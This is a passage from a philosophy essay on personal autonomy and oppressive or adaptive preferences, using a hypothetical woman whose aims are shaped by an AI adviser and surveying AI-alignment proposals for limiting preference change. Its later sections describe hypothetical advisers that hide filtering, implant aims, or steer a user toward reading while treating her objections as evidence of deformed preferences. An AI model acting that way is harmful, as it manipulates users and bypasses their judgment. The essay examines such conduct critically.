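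This charge is about motive, but ordinary upbringing gives a reason to doubt that motive alone determines whether a desire is someone's own. Suppose two couples raise their daughters to love farming, with the same chores, praise and freedom to leave. One couple thinks the life will suit their daughter, while the other needs somebody to take over the farm. It would be strange if only the first daughter's love of farming were her own, although the second might have a grievance against her parents. Bales could answer that a farmer's daughter has many other desires, whereas service is "the core of why you exist" for an artificial servant. That difference is important, but it concerns how much of a being the makers fixed and whether it can change, and both could be the same whatever the makers' motive.

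Bales also denies that good aims would solve the problem. He thinks that makers would impair the autonomy of beings they created solely to promote the good, who would be "mere hammers in the hands of morality." He therefore differs from anyone who confuses governing oneself with being governed by the right aims, since these beings would have the best possible aims. But he suspects that a being can remain autonomous if its makers choose its goals for its own flourishing and leave it substantial freedom to decide how to flourish. The developers of Ana's adviser meant well in all five cases, but the adviser clearly left her that freedom only in the open case.

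### Do the verdicts vindicate substantive accounts?

A substantive theorist can count the contrast between the estuary and the husband's career as a success for the substantive account. In the inherited-norm case, Ana meets most procedural conditions, as Luker's women do on Stoljar's interpretation. This is so even though no man, church or fashion house is pressing the norm on her and the developers of her adviser meant well. If people feel sure that the estuary aim is hers in the open case but unsure about the career aim, their judgments match what the substantive theorist expects.

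The theorist can also explain why value should matter to self-government. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen 2020) defends an account centred on responsiveness to genuine reasons and values. Someone drawn to this account might compare Ana to a captain who steers skilfully by a false chart. He turns the wheel himself, but he has less control over where the ship goes than he thinks. Ana wants to live well, but a false norm about marriage keeps her choices from achieving that.

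A proceduralist can accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion, since a captain with a bad chart may end up in the wrong place but is still in command. On this view, substantive accounts confuse having good aims with being autonomous. The paired cases support this objection. When Ana's aim was implanted, changing its content made her situation worse but did not make the aim any more foreign to her. When she was persuaded by frank argument, even a bad aim seemed to be hers. The overnight correction of the Deferential Wife likewise suggested that a person can acquire excellent values without governing herself at all.

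Suspicion of restrictions on content goes too far if it covers all of them, because someone who aims to let another person decide everything is giving up control of their own life.

Not everyone will accept these verdicts. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, points out that feminists have different intuitions about autonomy under oppression. Some see a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while others see the same person as a central example of someone who has lost it. If Khader is right, the verdicts on Ana are not neutral data, because people who disagree about the accounts may also disagree about her.

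Like Benson, Khader would rather ask what feminists need a conception of autonomy for. One use is as a character ideal, the sort of person who can question and resist oppression. For this purpose, abilities matter more than correct aims, and Khader mentions the ability to imagine oneself in different social roles. A woman who woke up with a belief in equality but had never practised imagining other lives might be helpless against the next oppressive norm she met, while a woman who had reasoned her way to a traditional marriage might be quite well prepared to resist it.

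### Requiring both process and content

Proceduralists have the most trouble with the inherited norm, and strong substantive theorists have the most trouble with the implanted aim. One possible response is to require both a sound process and acceptable content. The open aim would then count as Ana's own, the hidden and implanted aims would fail because of how she acquired them, and the inherited-norm aim would fail because of its content.

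Defenders could point to knowledge as a model. On a traditional view, a person knows something only if her belief is both justified and true, so neither a lucky guess nor a well-supported mistake counts as knowledge. This view is not usually criticized for combining two unrelated ideas. An implanted good aim would be like the lucky guess, and a carefully considered bad aim like the well-supported mistake.

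Truth is part of knowledge because knowing is a relation to the facts. The model assumes that governing oneself is similarly a relation to what is valuable, which proceduralists deny. A defender of the combined account has to argue for this assumption. Otherwise, adding a condition for each troublesome case will make the account fit the verdicts without explaining them.

The condition on content may also add little. If a sound process includes the ability to understand and weigh a rival norm, then Ana's aim in the inherited-norm case could already fail because she lacks that ability. The content condition would matter only for someone who did weigh the rivals and still chose to put her husband first. The convert is such a person, and a restriction on content is least convincing in her case.

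### A fault outside autonomy

Perhaps oppressive preferences are bad for people but still just as much their own. Serene Khader developed a view of this kind in a 2011 book on adaptive preferences, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* discusses. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and that others believe the person might be persuaded to change after examining it and living in better conditions. Unlike Elster, Khader does not require the preference to be irrational or unconscious.

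Khader prefers this diagnosis partly because talk of impaired autonomy directs attention to what is wrong with the person and away from her deprivation. She also warns that outsiders can misread people's choices. They may assume that someone most wants what she chose, when she is making the best of a bad situation. They may also overlook a trade-off, as with a woman who still cares about her health but risks HIV infection because refusing her husband could mean losing her income and physical safety. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for a failure to flourish.

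Nussbaum's example of Vasanti fits Khader's definition well. Staying with a violent husband endangers her basic flourishing, she came to accept the violence in bad conditions, and she might change her mind in better ones. The definition does not seem to cover Ana's aim in the inherited-norm case, because she is rich and healthy, and supporting a husband's career is compatible with at least basic flourishing. Someone could still object that the marriage is unfair or that Ana fails to respect herself as an equal, without denying that the aim is hers.

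The estuary aim doesn't conflict with Ana's flourishing, however she acquired it. Khader could use flourishing to judge only the content of aims and leave the implanted case to a separate account of autonomy. This division fits the paired cases, where changing how Ana acquired the aim altered how far it seemed to be hers, and changing its content mostly altered how good it was for her.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader mistakenly draws a metaphysical conclusion from moral and practical premises. Urging people to abandon their cultures' values may be disrespectful or ineffective, but it does not follow that their preferences are autonomous. This criticism of her argument seems right, but her conclusion could still be true for other reasons. The comparison between the two implanted aims is one such reason, since it does not depend on how anyone should treat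 Ana.

Under Khader's definition, a preference is not adaptive, however bad it is for the person, if she would clearly keep it in better conditions and after examining it. If the only fault in an adaptive preference is that it harms her flourishing, it isn't obvious why it should matter whether she would keep it. It would matter if keeping the preference in good conditions showed that it was really hers. But then Khader has not moved the whole problem outside autonomy, because one of her conditions resembles Christman's requirement that a person still accept an aim when she reflects on it in a variety of conditions.

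### Three dimensions of autonomy

Catriona Mackenzie thinks philosophers talk past one another because they treat autonomy as a single thing. She distinguishes three dimensions, each of which comes in degrees. Self-determination is the freedom and opportunity to make and carry out important choices. Self-governance is the skill to make choices that fit one's identity and commitments. Self-authorization is regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life, which involves being ready to answer for one's commitments, having appropriate self-respect and self-trust, and being recognized by others. The chapter *Relational autonomy* offers this analysis as a possible way to resolve the dispute between procedural and substantive theorists.

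According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mackenzie's proposal places Oshana's concern with control over one's circumstances under self-determination, the procedural accounts of Meyers and Friedman under self-governance, and accounts of answerability under self-authorization. The theorists would then be right about different aspects of autonomy. In the inherited-norm case, Ana has ample opportunities and may govern herself well, but her self-respect is doubtful because she ranks herself below her husband. In the implanted case, her self-respect is unaffected, but the procedure violates the freedom from manipulation that Mackenzie includes in self-determination.

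Separating the dimensions of autonomy describes Ana's situations more precisely than a single verdict can, but it does not settle how the dimensions fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether any of them is necessary or sufficient for autonomy, and whether someone could be fully autonomous with only one. Mackenzie says that they affect one another. For example, a girl with few opportunities may come to think she deserves no more, and then lose the confidence to judge for herself. But this does not give us a way to compare a person who is strong in one dimension with a person who is strong in another.

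Whether an aim is a person's own is mostly a question of self-governance, for which Mackenzie favours Christman's test of non-alienation. Her proposal therefore gives proceduralists much of what they wanted on that question. It also lets Hill and Benson say that a lack of self-respect damages autonomy without having to show that it makes every affected aim someone else's. It offers less to a strong substantive theorist who insists that some aims cannot be a person's own, however she came to them.

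Mackenzie denies that the dimensions need a fixed ranking, because people use the concept of autonomy for different purposes. She thinks a theory of citizenship might set a high standard for opportunities and a low one for skill in self-government. In medicine, it may matter most that a patient can judge by her own values and regards herself as entitled to decide. By those standards, Ana might be autonomous enough to refuse an operation the morning after the procedure gave her the estuary aim, even if that aim was not yet her own.

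## Who may act on a verdict that an aim is not one's own

Suppose Ana's sister learns about the overnight procedure and concludes that the love of estuaries isn't really Ana's. She could tell Ana what happened, hide Ana's waders, or pay a clinic to reverse the procedure while Ana sleeps. Which of these she may do depends partly on what follows from her verdict, and philosophers usually think a great deal does. Khader explains in her essay for *The Philosopher* that people defer to one another's decisions largely because they see those decisions as the other person's own. A doctor who accepts a patient's refusal of treatment normally reasons this way.

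*Autonomy respect and joint deliberation* (2022) derives several duties from respect for autonomy, including non-interference, deference to a person's authority over her own affairs, and limits on paternalism (overriding someone's will for her own good). On a broadly liberal view, these duties hold even when her values seem immoral or self-destructive. Calling one of her aims non-autonomous therefore seems to remove these protections from it.

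### Khader's case against requiring good social conditions

In 2020 Khader argued that one family of feminist accounts becomes dangerous for this reason. On these accounts, autonomy consists at least partly in having better social conditions than oppressed people actually have. Oshana requires access to a wide range of rights and options. Stoljar proposed in 2014 that a person must be able to defy oppressive norms without loss. Khader also includes the accounts of Mackenzie, who counts opportunities as part of self-determination, and Maud Gauthier-Chung, who holds that for practical purposes autonomy consists entirely in equal access to opportunities for well-being.

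Khader does not object to the causal view that good conditions help people develop the skills of autonomy. She also exempts Westlund's answerability account from her criticism, because a woman can be disposed to answer for her commitments regardless of how other people treat her.

Feminists want the concept of autonomy to serve certain purposes, and Khader thinks these accounts serve two of them badly. One is to supply an ideal of character that helps people resist oppression. Her example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and hides her irritation because her colleagues then find her competent and pleasant. Her career will probably suffer if she stops, but carrying on may reinforce the same demands on other women.

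These accounts leave it unclear what Lydia should do to be autonomous. If the opportunities that matter are the ones her society already rewards, such as professional success, she should keep straightening her hair, and a feminist ideal would recommend complying with a racist and sexist norm. If they are the opportunities of an equal society, she should behave as though she already lived in one and accept the penalties. Khader adds that one woman who ignores a norm is unlikely to weaken it, because changing norms usually takes collective action. Stoljar's 2014 condition gives Lydia no guidance, since being free to do something is not a reason to do it.

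A theorist who never meant to advise Lydia can dismiss this. Gauthier-Chung does not offer autonomy as an ideal of character, and the point of saying that Lydia lacks it may be to tell her employers what to change.

Autonomy is also supposed to limit paternalism, and here the objection is harder to escape. If autonomy entitles people to run their own lives, and good social conditions are part of autonomy, then oppressed people are by definition less entitled to run their lives than the people who oppress them. The usual argument against coercing them, that it would violate their autonomy, also loses much of its force. Coercion could even count as making them more autonomous. For example, Clare Chambers supports a ban on breast implants, which might well be the best way to give women the opportunity to live without being expected to have large breasts.

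These accounts can also hide what people lose under such policies. If opportunities and self-government are parts of a single good, a gain in opportunities may seem to make up for a loss of self-government. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy her beauty routine. A policy that ended it would take away something she cares about, but its supporters could describe the change as a pure gain in autonomy.

Khader, who has actual policies in mind, discusses girls who leave school early to marry. Some leave because of violence at school, and some because marriage offers more security than a diploma. Policymakers who assume that the girls lack agency may try to raise their aspirations without addressing the violence. They may also harm the girls directly, for example by denying microcredit to those who have left school.

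In *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, Holroyd similarly concludes that an account that makes standing in certain social relations necessary for autonomy cannot identify the people whom others ought to protect from hard paternalism, whichever relations it requires. Khader uses "hard paternalism" for paternalism that attaches high costs to what a person has chosen.

Tests of an aim's content raise a separate issue, because a person's aims and her circumstances can vary independently. In the inherited-norm case, Ana is rich and has plenty of options, but her aim fails most content tests. Khader agrees with Christman that such tests invalidate the choices of people who choose the "wrong" kinds of lives, and she thinks every account on which oppressed people have less autonomy risks licensing coercion. Even a procedural account may imply that oppressed people have less autonomy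 if oppression has kept them from practising reflection, though this would follow from their upbringing and not from the account's definition of autonomy.

Khader concedes that her argument against content tests is "not quite as logically tight". The definition of such a test doesn't guarantee that oppressed people will fail it. But they are the most likely to absorb norms that rank them below others, so in practice they will fail it more often. For example, under a test that rejects only self-subordinating aims, Ana would lose protection for her choices while her husband kept his.

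### Whether the verdict is disrespectful

Some proceduralists object to the verdict itself, even if no one acts on it. Christman imagines a woman who accepts a subservient position out of sincere and reflective religious devotion. He thinks that denying that she is autonomous is "tantamount to silencing [her] voice". If content-neutral and substantive accounts were otherwise about equally convincing, Friedman would choose a content-neutral one on grounds of respect, because people who hold a demanding ideal of autonomy will regard more people as failures.

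Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, argues that the objection that substantive accounts disrespect oppressed people is hard to state without circularity. Denying someone's autonomy would be disrespectful if she had it, but whether she has it is the question in dispute. The critics therefore need to know whom it would be disrespectful to call non-autonomous before they know what autonomy is. They tend to have in mind a woman who considers herself self-governing and reflects competently, but fails a substantive test because of her oppression. Daventry finds no good explanation of why the verdict would insult her. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about Frankfurt's unwilling addict, yet nobody has accused Frankfurt of disrespecting the man by calling him unfree.

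Daventry's discussion of paternalism distinguishes having the authority to govern oneself from succeeding at it. Someone who drifts into whatever career his friends suggest may be governing himself badly or not at all, but the decision is still his to make. Suzy Killmister holds that the capacity for autonomy is enough to give a person political standing, whether or not she exercises it. A substantive theorist can therefore deny that the Deferential Wife governs herself and still hold that nobody may overrule her.

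Meyers objects instead that value-laden accounts make the victims of injustice responsible for fighting it, since they must find ways around repressive institutions before they can count as autonomous. Daventry replies that the people who cause or benefit from oppression have at least as strong a duty to repair the damage. Any extra duties that oppressed people acquire would be unfair to them, but Carol Hay argues that unfair obligations are still obligations and that hiding them would understate the harm.

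Stoljar has defended relational accounts in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Stoljar (2024) and Daventry the view that merely calling someone non-autonomous does not imply disrespect. Stoljar's 2014 condition does not mean that anyone should force women to defy oppressive norms. Stoljar (2017) discusses Raz, who thinks the state should provide the options that autonomy requires. On that approach, finding that someone lacks autonomy is a reason to offer her more options.

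Khader doubts that providing options can be separated so neatly from coercing people. Compulsory vaccination, for example, is the best way to give everyone the opportunity not to have rubella. Oppressive norms also survive because most people comply with them, so giving someone a real opportunity to ignore a norm may require stopping others from following it. She also asks what anyone gains by calling opportunities "autonomy" rather than "opportunities". If opportunities are part of autonomy, then a girl whom sexism has kept out of an advanced maths class exercises her autonomy by accident when she mistakes the room number and ends up taking the class.

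For a verdict about a single aim, Daventry's distinction seems enough. Ana's sister could be right that the estuary aim isn't Ana's and still not be entitled to reverse it overnight, because the reversal would bypass Ana just as the first procedure did. The verdict does give her a strong reason to tell Ana the truth. *Autonomy respect and joint deliberation* points out that people can help establish or re-establish one another's autonomy through their dealings, and this conversation might do that for Ana. By the end, she may have given up the aim or adopted it for reasons of her own.

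Khader worries about what people with power do once they have a verdict that someone's aim is not that person's own. The worry is more serious when whoever gives the verdict can also change the aim.

### An adviser that applies the test itself

Suppose developers give Ana's adviser a content test and instruct it to help users whose aims fail the test. Ana mentions that she puts her husband's career first. The adviser classifies this as a deformed preference and starts filling her morning reading with articles about wetlands. It would be doing to her gradually what the household system did to the Deferential Wife in one night. If she objected, the adviser could treat her objection as further evidence that her preferences are deformed.

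An adviser that tried to correct people's internalized norms would often pick the wrong people, too. Lydia's conduct looks much the same whether she believes in the norms of her profession or is only bargaining with them. Suppose that 20,000 of an adviser's million users have internalized an oppressive norm, and that the adviser identifies 90% of them but misclassifies 5% of everyone else. It would flag 18,000 people correctly and 49,000 wrongly, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would not have internalized the norm.

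A procedural test gives users more say, but a system that can predict or shape their verdicts could use the test to justify any aim it gets them to endorse. Developers who rewarded an adviser for high rates of endorsement would encourage it to do this.

The most useful restriction on a content test is to apply it only to the adviser's own influence. Developers could stop the adviser from encouraging any aim that ranks a user below other people, without having it look for users who already hold such aims. It could still tell Ana openly that it thinks she undervalues her own work. If it were mistaken, the harm to her would be an irritating conversation.

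Proceduralists can refuse to count endorsement that the adviser produced. To do so, they would need some record of what Ana cared about beforehand, someone other than the adviser to question her, and an easy way to undo the influence. In the hidden case, the company could tell her about the filtering and switch it off without deciding whether her aim for the estuary is her own. These precautions work less well for the inherited norm, because whoever questions Ana may share it.

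If what matters is Ana's ability to judge, the adviser could give her practice at spotting bad recommendations and leave the choice of aims to her. But developers might come to treat a poor score as grounds for ignoring her refusals. A theorist who requires good social conditions for autonomy could have the adviser find Ana new options, such as an introduction to a cello teacher, as long as she can turn them down and keeps the options she already has.

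### Proposals for governing preference change

Kanwal and Tran (2026) address this problem in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. They start from evidence that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so an AI system that serves a person's preferences over a long period will also change those preferences. They propose that the system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only within five limits.

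The first two limits are procedural. The system may not create too much conflict among a person's immediate wants, practical goals, longer commitments and values, and she must endorse how things went, judging by the preferences she has at the end. The third limits how far the system may move her preferences from where they would otherwise have gone. The fourth requires that her factual errors not be expected to grow, but does not cover moral disagreements. The last requires the system to keep her future options open when it is unsure what she wants, and comes closest to a concern with her capacities. The goal itself has substantive content, since Kanwal and Tran include objective dimensions of flourishing in well-being.

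The endorsement limit has the same weakness that manipulation cases expose in Frankfurt's account. In the implanted case, the adviser gave Ana her final preferences, so she may look back on the procedure with delight. The paper calls its choice of standpoint a simplification and mentions judging over a longer window instead, but that would not help if every preference within the window came after the procedure.

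The limit on influence is supposed to cover such cases. Kanwal and Tran measure, at each moment, the distance between the preferences a person would be expected to have with the system and those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. They add up these distances over time and require the total to stay within a budget. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much Ana cares about the estuary, and the adviser has raised her score by 10 points. If the difference lasts two months, it uses up 20 points of the budget, and if it lasts two years, it uses up 240. A lasting change of heart that the open adviser brought about by argument would therefore use up more of the budget than a passing enthusiasm that the hidden adviser manufactured. They also cap the distance at any one moment, but neither the cap nor the budget depends on how the adviser changed her preferences.

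Kanwal and Tran also recognise that a baseline of non-intervention protects whatever was going to happen anyway. They say this baseline is inadequate where existing preferences encode structural harm, as with discrimination or addiction, and that preserving agency may then require intervention. If Ana had learned from her grandmother that wives come second, the budget would restrict an adviser that tried to talk her out of it. Making an exception for her requires judging that the norm is harmful, which takes a test of the norm's content. Kanwal and Tran do not supply such a test, though they want designers to state these judgments openly.

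### Flourishing and induced preferences

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, is more willing to rely on substantive values. The paper considers an economy where AI can do much of the valuable cognitive work. Economists often infer what benefits people from what they choose, but Ruan argues that this inference weakens when a system helps produce the wants it then satisfies. Ruan would measure value by how much something adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, which covers health, relationships and spiritual life as well as money.

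This is a standard of well-being, and it doesn't determine whether an aim is a person's own. The part that bears on autonomy is mostly procedural. The more power a system has over what people come to want, the stronger Ruan's requirements for disclosure, reflective endorsement, chances to contest and reverse the system's influence, and independent evidence that people are better off. Ruan also sets "agency floors", which include freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent, the ability to leave, and appeal to a human being. No gain elsewhere can compensate for breaching them. The hidden adviser breaches the floor against manipulation, even if years on the estuary make Ana healthier and happier than she has ever been.

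Critics of paternalism will ask who decides what flourishing is. Ruan answers that preference satisfaction is no more neutral, because it favours the institutions that have already shaped people's choices, and that explicit judgments people can contest are better than implicit ones under private control. Ruan recommends democratic oversight of the weights and thresholds, and opposes installing the theory as a single reward for an AI model. Ruan thinks that the more consequential a system is, the less legitimate it is for its developer alone to define what it should value.

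Democratic oversight only partly meets Khader's objection. A majority that believes wives come second could write that belief into the thresholds, and Ruan accepts that majorities can capture such a framework. The proposed remedies include protections for minorities, audits and rights of appeal. For Ana, the right to leave may matter more than any of these, since she can use it without persuading anyone that her idea of flourishing is correct.

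### Limits on what counts as a value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) try to avoid choosing people's values for them by restricting the form a value can take. They compare this to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. One proposal they discuss treats values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. Under it, wanting wealth would not count as a value, but wanting to be a compassionate friend would.

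The same researchers describe interviews in which a language model asks people how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. People may name only the outcome they favour if asked for a preference, or produce a slogan if asked for a principle. The model instead asks what they would pay attention to when choosing what to say to her, which might be whether the words were kind or supportive. An adviser who questioned Ana this way could learn that she loves the estuary for the patient outdoor work, which she might also find elsewhere.

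Edelman and colleagues also want systems to distinguish value changes a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. They suggest that a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or omission in it, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might settle on respect for the person she is talking to. This procedural test is demanding and somewhat like a test of competence, because a person must be able to say what the new value gets right that the old one missed.

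Ana could not say this on the first morning in the implanted case, but in the inherited-norm case she might think she could, explaining that her old ambitions had overlooked what a wife owes her husband. Edelman and colleagues want improvement judged from the standpoint of the person or her moral community, so an adviser that followed them would struggle to reject her explanation if her community agreed with it. But Edelman and colleagues also regard the abolition of slavery as real progress, backed by more general moral principles. Someone could argue in the same way that equality between spouses corrects an omission in Ana's norm, but Ana would have to be able to see the omission.

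### Developers' written rules

Edelman and colleagues criticize rules that developers write in ordinary language, citing Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec as examples. A model instructed to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the concepts. They argue that nobody can predict which it will do without some account of how helpfulness relates to learning and integrity.

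These rules take a largely procedural view of autonomy. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection and forbids influence that bypasses people's rational agency. OpenAI's 2025 versions of the Model Spec tell the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and they count selective emphasis and omission as steering. Ana's hidden adviser would break both sets of rules, no matter how much the estuary benefits her. The adviser in the inherited-norm case gives its advice frankly and has no known agenda, so its developers could read every conversation and find no obvious violation.

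The deference case depends on how much reflection the rule about reliance requires. Ana already endorses her policy, but her endorsement would mean more if she had spent a few months choosing her own projects first.
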